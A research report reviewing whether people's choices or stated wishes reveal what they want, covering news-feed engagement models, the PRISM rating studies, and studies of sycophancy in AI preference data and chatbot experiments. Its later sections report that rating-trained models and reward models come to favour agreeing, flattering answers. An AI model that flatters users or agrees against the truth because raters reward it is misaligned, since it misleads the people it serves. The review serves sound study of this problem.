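A choice is good evidence of what a person wants on reflection when she understands the options, has had a chance to learn from similar choices and would choose the same way at another time. Choices about news often don't meet these conditions. A reader picks a column by its headline, seldom finds out whether it misled her, and may choose differently on a rushed weekday morning than on a Sunday afternoon. Many economists would still, with good reason, trust her clicks over anything she tells a pollster.

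### The case for trusting choices

A reader who chooses to spend ten minutes on a column gives up whatever else she could have done with the time, while a survey answer commits her to nothing. If she says she wants both sides but never reads the opposing one, the simplest explanation is that she doesn't want it much. The economist Murray Rothbard took a strong version of this view in his 1956 essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that we should deduce people's specific desires from what they do.

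*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives three reasons for deferring to people's choices. Choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may lead to better government, and letting people choose may matter for its own sake. Only the first reason depends on people choosing well, so evidence that they make mistakes doesn't refute the other two.

Another objection is that second-guessing people is paternalistic. Anyone who overrules a reader's click has to substitute another judgement, often their own. An editor who is sure that readers would want balance "on reflection" may just want them to read what the editor likes. Even Beshears and colleagues, who think choices often mislead, would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism if they had to pick one. They think governments should advise people only when several different measures of people's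 true interests agree, and only if people remain free to ignore the advice.

This objection is weaker against a company that runs a news feed, because the company has to put some post first, whereas a government can decline to give advice. Ranking by clicks gives more weight to the choices people make while scrolling than to more deliberate ones, such as the subscriptions of Levy's participants. The company can't decide which kind should count just by respecting people's choices.

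### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues identify five features of a decision that make it a poor guide to a person's interests. They take most of their evidence from American retirement savings, where economists can measure the consequences.

Passively staying with a default is weak evidence of wanting it. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The employees' wishes are unlikely to have differed that much. The same caution applies to the three-quarters of X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment who had been using the default feed.

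Complexity and marketing also make choices a poorer guide to what people want on reflection. In one study that Beshears and colleagues cite, participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Some funds charge about ten times as much as others that track the same American share index, and people pay the higher fees partly because of effective branding. A reader choosing among hundreds of news outlets is in a similar position, because she knows most of them only by name and first sees each article as a headline written to attract her.

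Inexperience may matter most for news. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to the choices of experienced people. But a news reader faces no similar penalty for believing a slanted column. She can read about taxes for twenty years without learning which columnist misled her, so a long record of similar clicks may show only that nothing has corrected her choices.

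The remaining problem is timing. Beshears and colleagues give an example of a person who counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value, and their numbers work just as well for reading. Suppose a careful article by a political opponent costs the reader 4 units of effort and gives her 6 units of understanding the next day. On Friday, she considers reading it on Sunday:

−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

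That is positive, so she plans to read it. When Sunday comes, the effort is immediate and she counts it in full:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

She puts it off. She could go on like this every week, sincerely planning to read the other side and never doing it.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose using a person's choices to judge what is better for her, but only where those choices are consistent. Roughly, one option is better for her than another if she never picks the second when both are available. If a reader always chooses her newspaper over a hoax site, the newspaper is better for her by this rule. The rule can't rank agreeable columns against balanced ones if she picks the former on weekdays and the latter on Sundays.

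Bernheim and Rangel would also disregard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We don't conclude that they are indifferent to being hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel treat wrong forecasts about the consequences of a choice in the same way. On that basis, we could disregard some choices of agreeable news, such as those of people who overestimate how unpleasant the other side's speeches will be, but not the choice of a reader who knows exactly what the opposing column is like and doesn't want it.

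This still leaves the conflict between Friday's plan and Sunday's choice. Some people would trust the plan because she made it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust Sunday's choice because people think about a reward too abstractly beforehand and appreciate it properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that no record of choices can settle this. Asking the reader which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular time, and answering in advance favours the view from a distance. She would then need another choice to justify that one, and so on without end.

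The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic difficulty. Economists usually check whether choices reveal a stable preference by testing their consistency. Someone who takes A when B is available shouldn't take B from another menu that also includes A. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's counterexample of the last apple. A polite guest takes nothing when offered only one apple, but takes an apple when offered two. Her choices break the rule because she likes apples but doesn't like taking the last one, not because she is confused.

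Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. If a reader skips an opponent's column on Monday and reads one on Tuesday, her clicks alone don't show whether she is fickle or taking the two sides in turn.

### Wants about wants

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to have or act on a desire. He compared two drug addicts, one who wishes his craving didn't move him to take the drug and another who is content with it. Both take the drug, so their behaviour looks the same. Similarly, two readers could click on the same agreeable column every morning, even though one of them wishes to be less drawn to it.

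Wants about wants come close to what this report calls reflective preferences, but they aren't necessarily well considered. A person may wish she enjoyed opera because her friends do. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order wants are still just wants, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why they should have special authority. If we appeal to a still higher want to support them, we get the same kind of regress that Bernheim and Rangel found with choices about choices.

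Peter Railton (1986) instead imagines a version of the person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors of reasoning, and asks what this idealised self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse because it is hard to digest. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

The idealised self is advising the actual person, which matters because the two may need different things. A fully informed version of our reader would have no use for a balanced article, since she would already know every argument about the tax. But she might well want the actual reader, who has heard only half the arguments, to read one.

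The main objection to such accounts is that a person may have no single answer to reach. David Velleman pointed out in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and that people may come to want different things depending on the presentation. Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that experience changes the person who is judging, so someone who has fully taken in one way of life may no longer be able to judge another as she would have before. Even in a small case like the tax, the reader might reach one view if she hears first from a nurse whose ward needs the money and then from a shopkeeper who may have to close, and a different view if she hears from them in the opposite order. It's not obvious which view would be the reflective one.

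Psychological research gives this worry some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A reader with no firm view on how much balance she wants might therefore come to like columns she agrees with partly because she clicked on them. Bernheim adds that some people may decide by following simple procedures without coherent goals, in which case there would be no true preference to find.

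A more modest standard avoids some of these problems. If the reader gives the same answer on different days, with the arguments in a different order, and after someone has corrected her factual mistakes, we have good reason to call it her reflective preference. If her answer keeps changing, she may not have a reflective preference yet.

### A model of the impulsive reader

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how even large amounts of behavioural data can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. It starts with a party guest who finds that she has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she might be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

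One model represents a social media user as two decision-makers. When an item appeals to her impulsive self, she automatically continues to the next one. When it doesn't, her deliberate self decides whether to stay. Her deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all. The company in the model wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay, so its mistakes come from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

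A simplified version with invented numbers compares two news feeds. If a reader has the same chance c of continuing after each item, she reads 1 / (1 − c) items on average.

| | Balanced feed | Agreeable feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing after each item | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average number of items read | 2 | 10 |
| Value of each item to the reader | 2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of each item in time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
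| Net value of a visit | 2 × 1.7 = 3.4 | 10 × (−0.1) = −1 |

A company that ranks the feeds by engagement will prefer the agreeable one by five to one, although the reader would have been better off not opening it. The example assumes that agreeable news is worth less to people and doesn't prove it. If each agreeable item were worth 0.8 instead of 0.2, the visit would have a net value of 10 × 0.5 = 5, and engagement would rank the feeds correctly. The company would see the same sessions in both cases.

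The full model allows for the fact that people get their fill. At first the user gets value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once her interest runs out, she gains nothing more, but her impulsive self may keep her there, with probability p after each item. The expected net value of a visit is

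(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

and the expected number of items is 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p). Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so that she wants two items on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content harder to put down.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
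| 0.9 | 11 if she opened the app | −5, so she stays away |

Every increase in p up to 0.8 looks like an improvement from the company's side, because sessions keep getting longer. Sessions are longest at 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If p rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". Quitting of this kind might explain why some of a site's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

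In this model, content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. A well-argued debate could be both more gripping and more valuable than a dull summary, so engagement and value would rise together, at least up to a point. Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when no one is acting on impulse, if content takes longer to give people what they came for. A news site that spreads one set of facts over six articles will get more reading time than one that puts them all in one article.

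The model's conclusions about welfare depend on treating the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but Bernheim and Rangel think choices can't justify it. Someone who believes that people overthink their pleasures could accept the arithmetic and still deny that the last nine items were a waste of time.

### What return visits add

Since the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, return visits can show whether a person values it on reflection, which session length doesn't. In the example of the two feeds, a reader who correctly expects to lose 1 from the agreeable feed will stop opening it but keep returning to the balanced one. A company that saw sessions getting longer while fewer people came back would have reason to suspect that its content appealed more to impulse than to what people want on reflection.

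A return visit shows only that the reader expects to gain something, however little. She would return to a feed worth 0.1 a visit just as she would to one worth 3.4. How often she visits is more informative if the value of her time varies. With the numbers above, the agreeable feed is worth opening only when the time she spends on an item is worth less than 0.2 to her, while the balanced feed is worth opening whenever that time is worth less than 2. She might therefore open the agreeable feed only on idle days and the balanced feed even when she is busy.

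Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other checks. A company could insert a suggested break into the feed. If many people leave as soon as they reach it, impulse was probably keeping them there. The company could also ask users how long they want to spend and compare their answers with how long they stay. Low regret is not enough by itself, though, since people who never open the app have none.

Return visits stop being useful evidence of what people want on reflection when they return out of habit. Suppose the reader opens the agreeable feed every morning without thinking about it. In 30 days she reads 300 items and loses 30 units of value. If she opens the balanced feed on only 20 mornings, she reads 40 items and gains 68. The agreeable feed now scores higher on both session length and return visits, even though it is worse for her.

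Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit to future work, but there is evidence that it matters. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in 2022 that people they paid to cut down on social media continued to use it less after the payments ended, as we would expect if their earlier use was partly habitual. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how people decide, but it makes it hard to treat every return visit as an endorsement. People can also end up on a site because a friend sent them a link, with no chance to deliberate beforehand about whether to visit.

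### The limits of asking

Behaviour is hard to interpret, but what people say they want needs as much scrutiny as what they click on. Earlier sections described how people adjust survey answers to impress others. They may also adjust them to think well of themselves.

Bernheim gives the example of someone who can split a prize fairly with a partner or keep all of it. She splits it because she would feel guilty otherwise, but she might be happier if someone else decided that she would keep it all, which would spare her the guilt. None of her choices can reveal this, because she would feel responsible for whatever she chose. In the same way, a reader might ask for a balanced feed to avoid feeling narrow-minded, but be happier if the feed gave her only her own side without asking her. Her request can still be sincere, and if she really values being fair-minded, it may be the best evidence of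 what she wants on reflection, even though she would enjoy the result less.

People also have limited insight into why they choose things. In a study from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. A reader who explains that she chose a column for its clear writing may be right, but she may also be making a reasonable guess.

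People seem to form some preferences only when they are asked about them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people's preferences changed with the order of the questions, or with whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey on moral and political questions and used sleight of hand to reverse some of their answers. When asked to discuss their responses, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. So a thoughtful explanation doesn't prove that a person has a settled view.

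Stated intentions have a poor record too. Beshears and colleagues describe a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those said they planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. They may have procrastinated or given the answer that sounded responsible.

Beshears and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should give self-reports some weight, because it would be odd to judge what is good for someone without considering her own opinion. Researchers can also ask about a choice at times when they can't observe one, such as four hours before dinner instead of at the table, and they can ask how confident people are. Investors who chose cheap index funds were more confident in their choice than those who chose expensive ones, so low confidence may indicate that a choice doesn't reflect what the person wants.

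Asking people again later can also help. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their conversations with AI models straight afterwards, and again when a browser extension detected a related event, such as a travel booking. In 71 follow-ups over two weeks, participants who changed their rating of an answer's trustworthiness mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The sample was tiny, and the extension tracked topics like shopping and travel, where people soon find out whether advice was good. A later rating isn't automatically better, because someone might mark down good holiday advice after it rained. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat either rating as the correct one, and any training method that aims at reflective judgements will also have difficulty choosing between them.

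### A considered wish to avoid opponents

People who reflect on what they want won't necessarily choose balanced information. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds by what users said they wanted, people saw fewer political tweets from the other side. Some of those users may have answered carelessly, but others could have had good reasons. A person might already know her opponents' arguments, be tired of insults against people like her, or want half an hour in the evening without politics.

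A person can want balanced information and also want to avoid opponents. A fair-minded reporter can present both sides' arguments without quoting posts from angry partisans. A reader could block every conservative on Twitter and still want an accurate account of the conservative case before she votes on a tax. A feed of individual tweets can't easily satisfy both wishes, so when she rejects a tweet from the other side, we don't know whether she is rejecting the argument or the person making it.

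A researcher could test this by offering her the same argument in a calm summary from a source she trusts. If she accepts, she was probably avoiding the people or their tone. If she declines even though she expects the summary to be civil and accurate, she probably doesn't want the argument. The researcher could then check whether she has overestimated how unpleasant reading it would be, and whether she feels the same a week later.

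If she still declines, the best conclusion is that she doesn't want balance on this question, even on reflection. There may be a good argument that she should hear the other side anyway because her vote affects other people, but it would be based on her fellow citizens' interests, not her own preferences.

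## What do people reward when they rate AI answers?

People mostly give higher ratings to AI answers that are long and relevant. Many also say that an answer should cover several viewpoints, but their ratings show only weak evidence of this preference, partly because it is hard to measure how many viewpoints an answer covers.

Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset that records both what people said they wanted from AI models and how they rated particular answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Participants first used sliders to show how much they valued certain qualities in an AI model, such as being factual or summarising multiple viewpoints.

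The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something connected with their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Popular controversial topics included abortion and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Without being told what a good answer should look like, participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100.

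These models are now three years old, and the researchers told them to answer in 50 words or fewer. The results may not apply to longer answers from current models.

### Features of highly rated answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the survey answers with the ratings, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of the participants. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same message from the same person. Otherwise, differences in ratings might only show that some people are generous or that some questions are easy to answer well. Their model is roughly

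rating = baseline for the conversation + (weight × feature) for each of 12 features + model + position on screen + chance

Including the model that wrote the answer matters too, because a good model might happen to write long answers.

Seven of the 12 features were attempts to measure qualities from the survey. For example, the researchers measured multiple viewpoints by counting phrases such as "on the other hand", "critics" and "both sides". The other five features, such as length, were not in the survey. The table shows how many rating points were associated with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features.

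| Feature of the answer | Rating points | Matching quality in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 | Helpful and relevant |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Well written and coherent |
| Viewpoint phrases | +0.65 | Multiple viewpoints |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Safe |
| Numbers and names | −0.51 | Factual and informative |
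| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | None |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the researchers had never asked participants whether they cared about it. The association was 5.56 points, which is modest compared with the 52 points between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained about 20% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all 12 features raised this to only 26%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

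The study also can't show that length itself raised the ratings, because longer answers usually contain more information. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could choose any topic, perhaps because disputed questions take more explaining. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 1.18 points less in the controversial conversations. In their own analysis, Kirk and colleagues found that outright refusals lowered scores more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Participants may therefore have partly accepted a model's unwillingness to take sides, as long as it still answered.

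### Do stated priorities predict ratings?

If people know what they want, those who say a quality matters especially to them should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person's survey answers:

weight on a quality = average weight + γ × stated priority

The stated priority is how far a person rated that quality above or below the other six, in standard deviations. If γ is zero, priorities make no difference. The largest of the seven γ values was 0.69, for relevance, so someone who put helpfulness one standard deviation above her average priority would give relevance a weight of about 4.4 instead of 3.7. The average of the seven was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

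The result changed when the researchers measured the qualities using participants' ratings instead of the text. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite opening answer on the same seven qualities. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how strong other participants thought each model was on each quality. The average γ was then 0.93, clearly above zero. A person who cared especially about safety, for example, tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that other people considered safe.

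Stated priorities carried information about specific qualities, even though people who liked a model may have rated it highly on everything. The seven profiles were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92, but when the researchers matched each priority with the profile for a different quality, the average γ fell to −0.06.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement?

The figure of 0.09 seems to show that people don't know what they value in an answer, but it could also arise if they do know and the researchers measured the wrong thing. For example, a reader might always reward answers that seem safe to her, but her ratings will be unrelated to a count of cautionary phrases if the count doesn't identify those answers.

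Most of the text measures had this problem. Cautionary phrases were almost unrelated to how safe participants thought an answer was, and numbers and names were almost unrelated to how factual they thought it was. Viewpoint phrases did somewhat better, but they are still a crude measure. An answer can set out the cases for and against a tax without using any of these phrases, and it can also say that opinions vary without describing any of them.

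Poor measurement probably doesn't explain everything, however. The profiles average many people's opinions, which removes noise, and they describe a model's general reputation rather than the particular answer someone rated. Chen and colleagues tried a third measure, which combined all 12 text features to best predict participants' perceptions. Its average γ was 0.42, between the averages for the other two measures, but the differences were too uncertain to show how much of the gap came from measurement.

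People's written comments suggest that they have some insight into what they reward when the subject is concrete. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. But participants' relative priorities among the seven survey qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

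The reasons people gave for choosing an answer closely matched the qualities they saw in it, but had little to do with its measurable features. Someone can correctly say she chose an answer because it seemed informative without realising that its length helped make it seem that way. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were similarly unaware that the stockings' position had influenced their choice.

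Information about a particular person did not help much in predicting which answers they would prefer. A model that knew nothing about the person ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Participants' survey priorities did not detectably improve predictions. However, most participants had held only about six conversations, which is too few to estimate one person's tastes accurately.

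### How much did multiple viewpoints count?

Participants rated the importance of summarising multiple viewpoints at 76 out of 100 on average, which placed it fifth of the seven qualities. Helpfulness scored about 90, and reflecting the participant's own values or cultural perspective came last at 54. As in the Reuters Institute's surveys, people said they cared more about hearing a range of views than about hearing their own.

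That 22-point lead disappeared when participants explained their actual choices. As reasons for preferring an answer, they gave multiple viewpoints an average score of 66 and reflecting their values an average of 67. The comparison is imperfect because participants could mark either reason as not applicable, and often did when the topic was uncontroversial. They also had to choose among the answers on the screen, which may not have differed much in how many viewpoints they covered.

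In the ratings, viewpoint phrases carried less than an eighth as much weight as length. Later in each conversation, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight on viewpoint phrases fell to 0.01, while longer answers still had a 1.84-point advantage.

However, when participants favoured longer answers, they may partly have been rewarding balance. They perceived longer answers as covering more viewpoints, and this association was about as strong as the one for viewpoint phrases. An answer of around 50 words has little room for a second side, so the longer ones may have been more balanced. The statistical model's estimate for length would then include some of the appeal of hearing both sides. Or participants may have assumed that longer answers were more thorough. In either case, a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour length, whether or not the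 extra words present another viewpoint.

The model profiles give better evidence that people's stated wish for balance is related to how they rate models. People who said multiple viewpoints were especially important to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that others thought covered multiple viewpoints well. In an analysis that included all three kinds of measure, γ for this quality was 0.94, close to the average for factuality, safety and the other qualities.

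### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. The share who used AI models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but their stated preferences had barely changed. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made edits, mostly small.

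Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had trained a second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings while also adapting it to each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions. After seeing one answer from each, participants chose the personally adapted model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary one 22% and the one with a description 17.7%. People preferred the answers from models trained on ratings, but most of the benefit came from everyone's ratings rather than the participant's own.

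Much of the benefit also came from length. Every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of winning by 1.57, enough to raise a 25% chance to about 34%. First answers from the two trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model. The trained models' advantage shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for length, although the personally adapted model kept some of it.

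The researchers also had a language model score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on ratings raised sycophancy by half a point and made the models more specific and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded all three traits. Among conversations of the same length, ratings out of 100 were about 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for acting like a friend.

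On average, a model's ratings were no different if it took a clear position than if it hedged. People may still have cared about balance, because they may have rewarded opinions they shared and marked down ones they disliked. The score measured how opinionated a model was, but not whether the participant agreed with its opinions.

Kirk and colleagues warn that sycophancy and friendliness may harm people in the long run, even though people rate these traits highly after a few minutes. They couldn't test this in their experiment because sessions lasted 52 minutes on average.

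It did show how much the method of asking matters. Participants rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 69% of the time. Engagement matched stated preferences even less often. The model that people wrote to first, or most, was their stated favourite in only 30 to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for random picks among four models.

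When OpenAI's GPT-4o read each participant's conversations and role-played that participant, it picked the same favourite as the real person 40% of the time. It did reproduce the broad pattern of which models people liked, so AI judges may be adequate for comparing models overall but not for learning what one person wants.

### Slanted and neutral answers about politics

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people directly about political slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Respondents compared answers in pairs and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The study collected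 180,126 such judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, respondents judged the new answers to be less biased and higher in quality, and trusted them more. On the death penalty, for example, one model's original answer contained only arguments for abolition, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that American states remain divided.

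In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round that used models available in late summer 2025. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned toward their own party more highly than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted.

This is stronger evidence that people like balance than anything in PRISM, but people may call an answer unslanted because they like it, just as some Fox News viewers consider the channel impartial. The neutrality instruction partly avoids this problem, since the researchers decided which answers would be neutral. Even so, Republicans may have preferred the neutral answers because they were closer to their own views than the left-leaning ones. The Democrats' high ratings for unslanted answers in the second round are harder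 to explain that way.

Asking people to look for bias probably also made them care more about it than they would in an ordinary conversation. And they were judging answers to someone else's question rather than choosing a chatbot to talk to, as people do in other experiments.

Respondents may have been rewarding a neutral tone as much as balanced content. Neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Hall also points out to Harrison that perceived neutrality and accuracy may not go together.

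### Does preference data favour agreement?

People who have just told a chatbot their opinion have more reason to want agreement than survey respondents comparing two texts about the death penalty. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that raters reward this kind of agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being picked.

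Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

To test whether people prefer truth or agreement when the two conflict, Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers usually preferred an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why over one that convincingly agreed with it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions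 it still scored the agreeing answer higher almost half the time. The crowdworkers did not necessarily believe the misconceptions, and people who did might have liked the agreeing answers more.

Later studies also found small effects. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers in four datasets were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored the answers in three datasets on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

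| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

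Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

Their figures are less reassuring about disputed moral questions, where people in these datasets favoured agreement at least as much as when the user was right about a fact. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, where there is substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, the gap was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 14.7 in HH-RLHF. For true factual claims, it was 14.2 and 14.5. The gap was smaller for contested factual claims, at 7.8 and 9.8 points. These comparisons don't adjust for length or overall quality, and an agreeable answer can still mention the other side.

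In Community Alignment, the gap on contested moral and interpersonal claims was only 3.3 points. On moral claims that the grading model labelled invalid, Chatbot Arena had a gap of 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer, while in Community Alignment that answer was slightly more likely to lose.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each dataset was collected may explain the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's raters came from five countries and took part in a project about differing values. People may be more willing to reward disagreement when they are thinking about values in general than when their own opinion is at stake. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so a fair test would show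 the same pairs of answers to people in each role.

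## Do users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to a balanced one?

Users usually prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to a balanced one when they are talking about their own lives. In an experiment where people tried three kinds of chatbot on a personal problem, a majority wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them, even though one of the others was neutral. But people don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give. Most experiments have compared agreement with criticism, so they provide little evidence of the demand for balance.

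Agreeable answers had only a small advantage in the rating datasets. Most participants in the chatbot experiments had more at stake, because they had just described a quarrel, a political opinion or a decision of their own. Researchers usually call the agreeing chatbot in these experiments sycophantic, although it sometimes agrees with people who are right.

### Agreement or disapproval

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 Americans discuss a real quarrel from their past with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

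After eight rounds of chat, people who used the agreeing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a single answer. The gaps in rated quality and likelihood of reuse were the same size. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, in which the quality gap was about 15%.

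Neither chatbot was balanced. The critical one condemned people whatever they had done. Because the researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, some participants had probably behaved reasonably and could fairly rate a chatbot lower for saying they hadn't. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as implied approval. If someone asks whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding, she may take an answer that doesn't criticise her to mean she wasn't.

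People also prefer agreement in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with chatbots. Participants consistently preferred, and chose to interact with, chatbots that validated their beliefs over chatbots that challenged them. The challenging chatbot in the first experiment also tried to open people up to other perspectives (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). That made it closer to balanced than Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot, but it still challenged whatever the participant believed.

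Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who wants an impartial adviser could therefore choose the agreeing chatbot, believing it is one.

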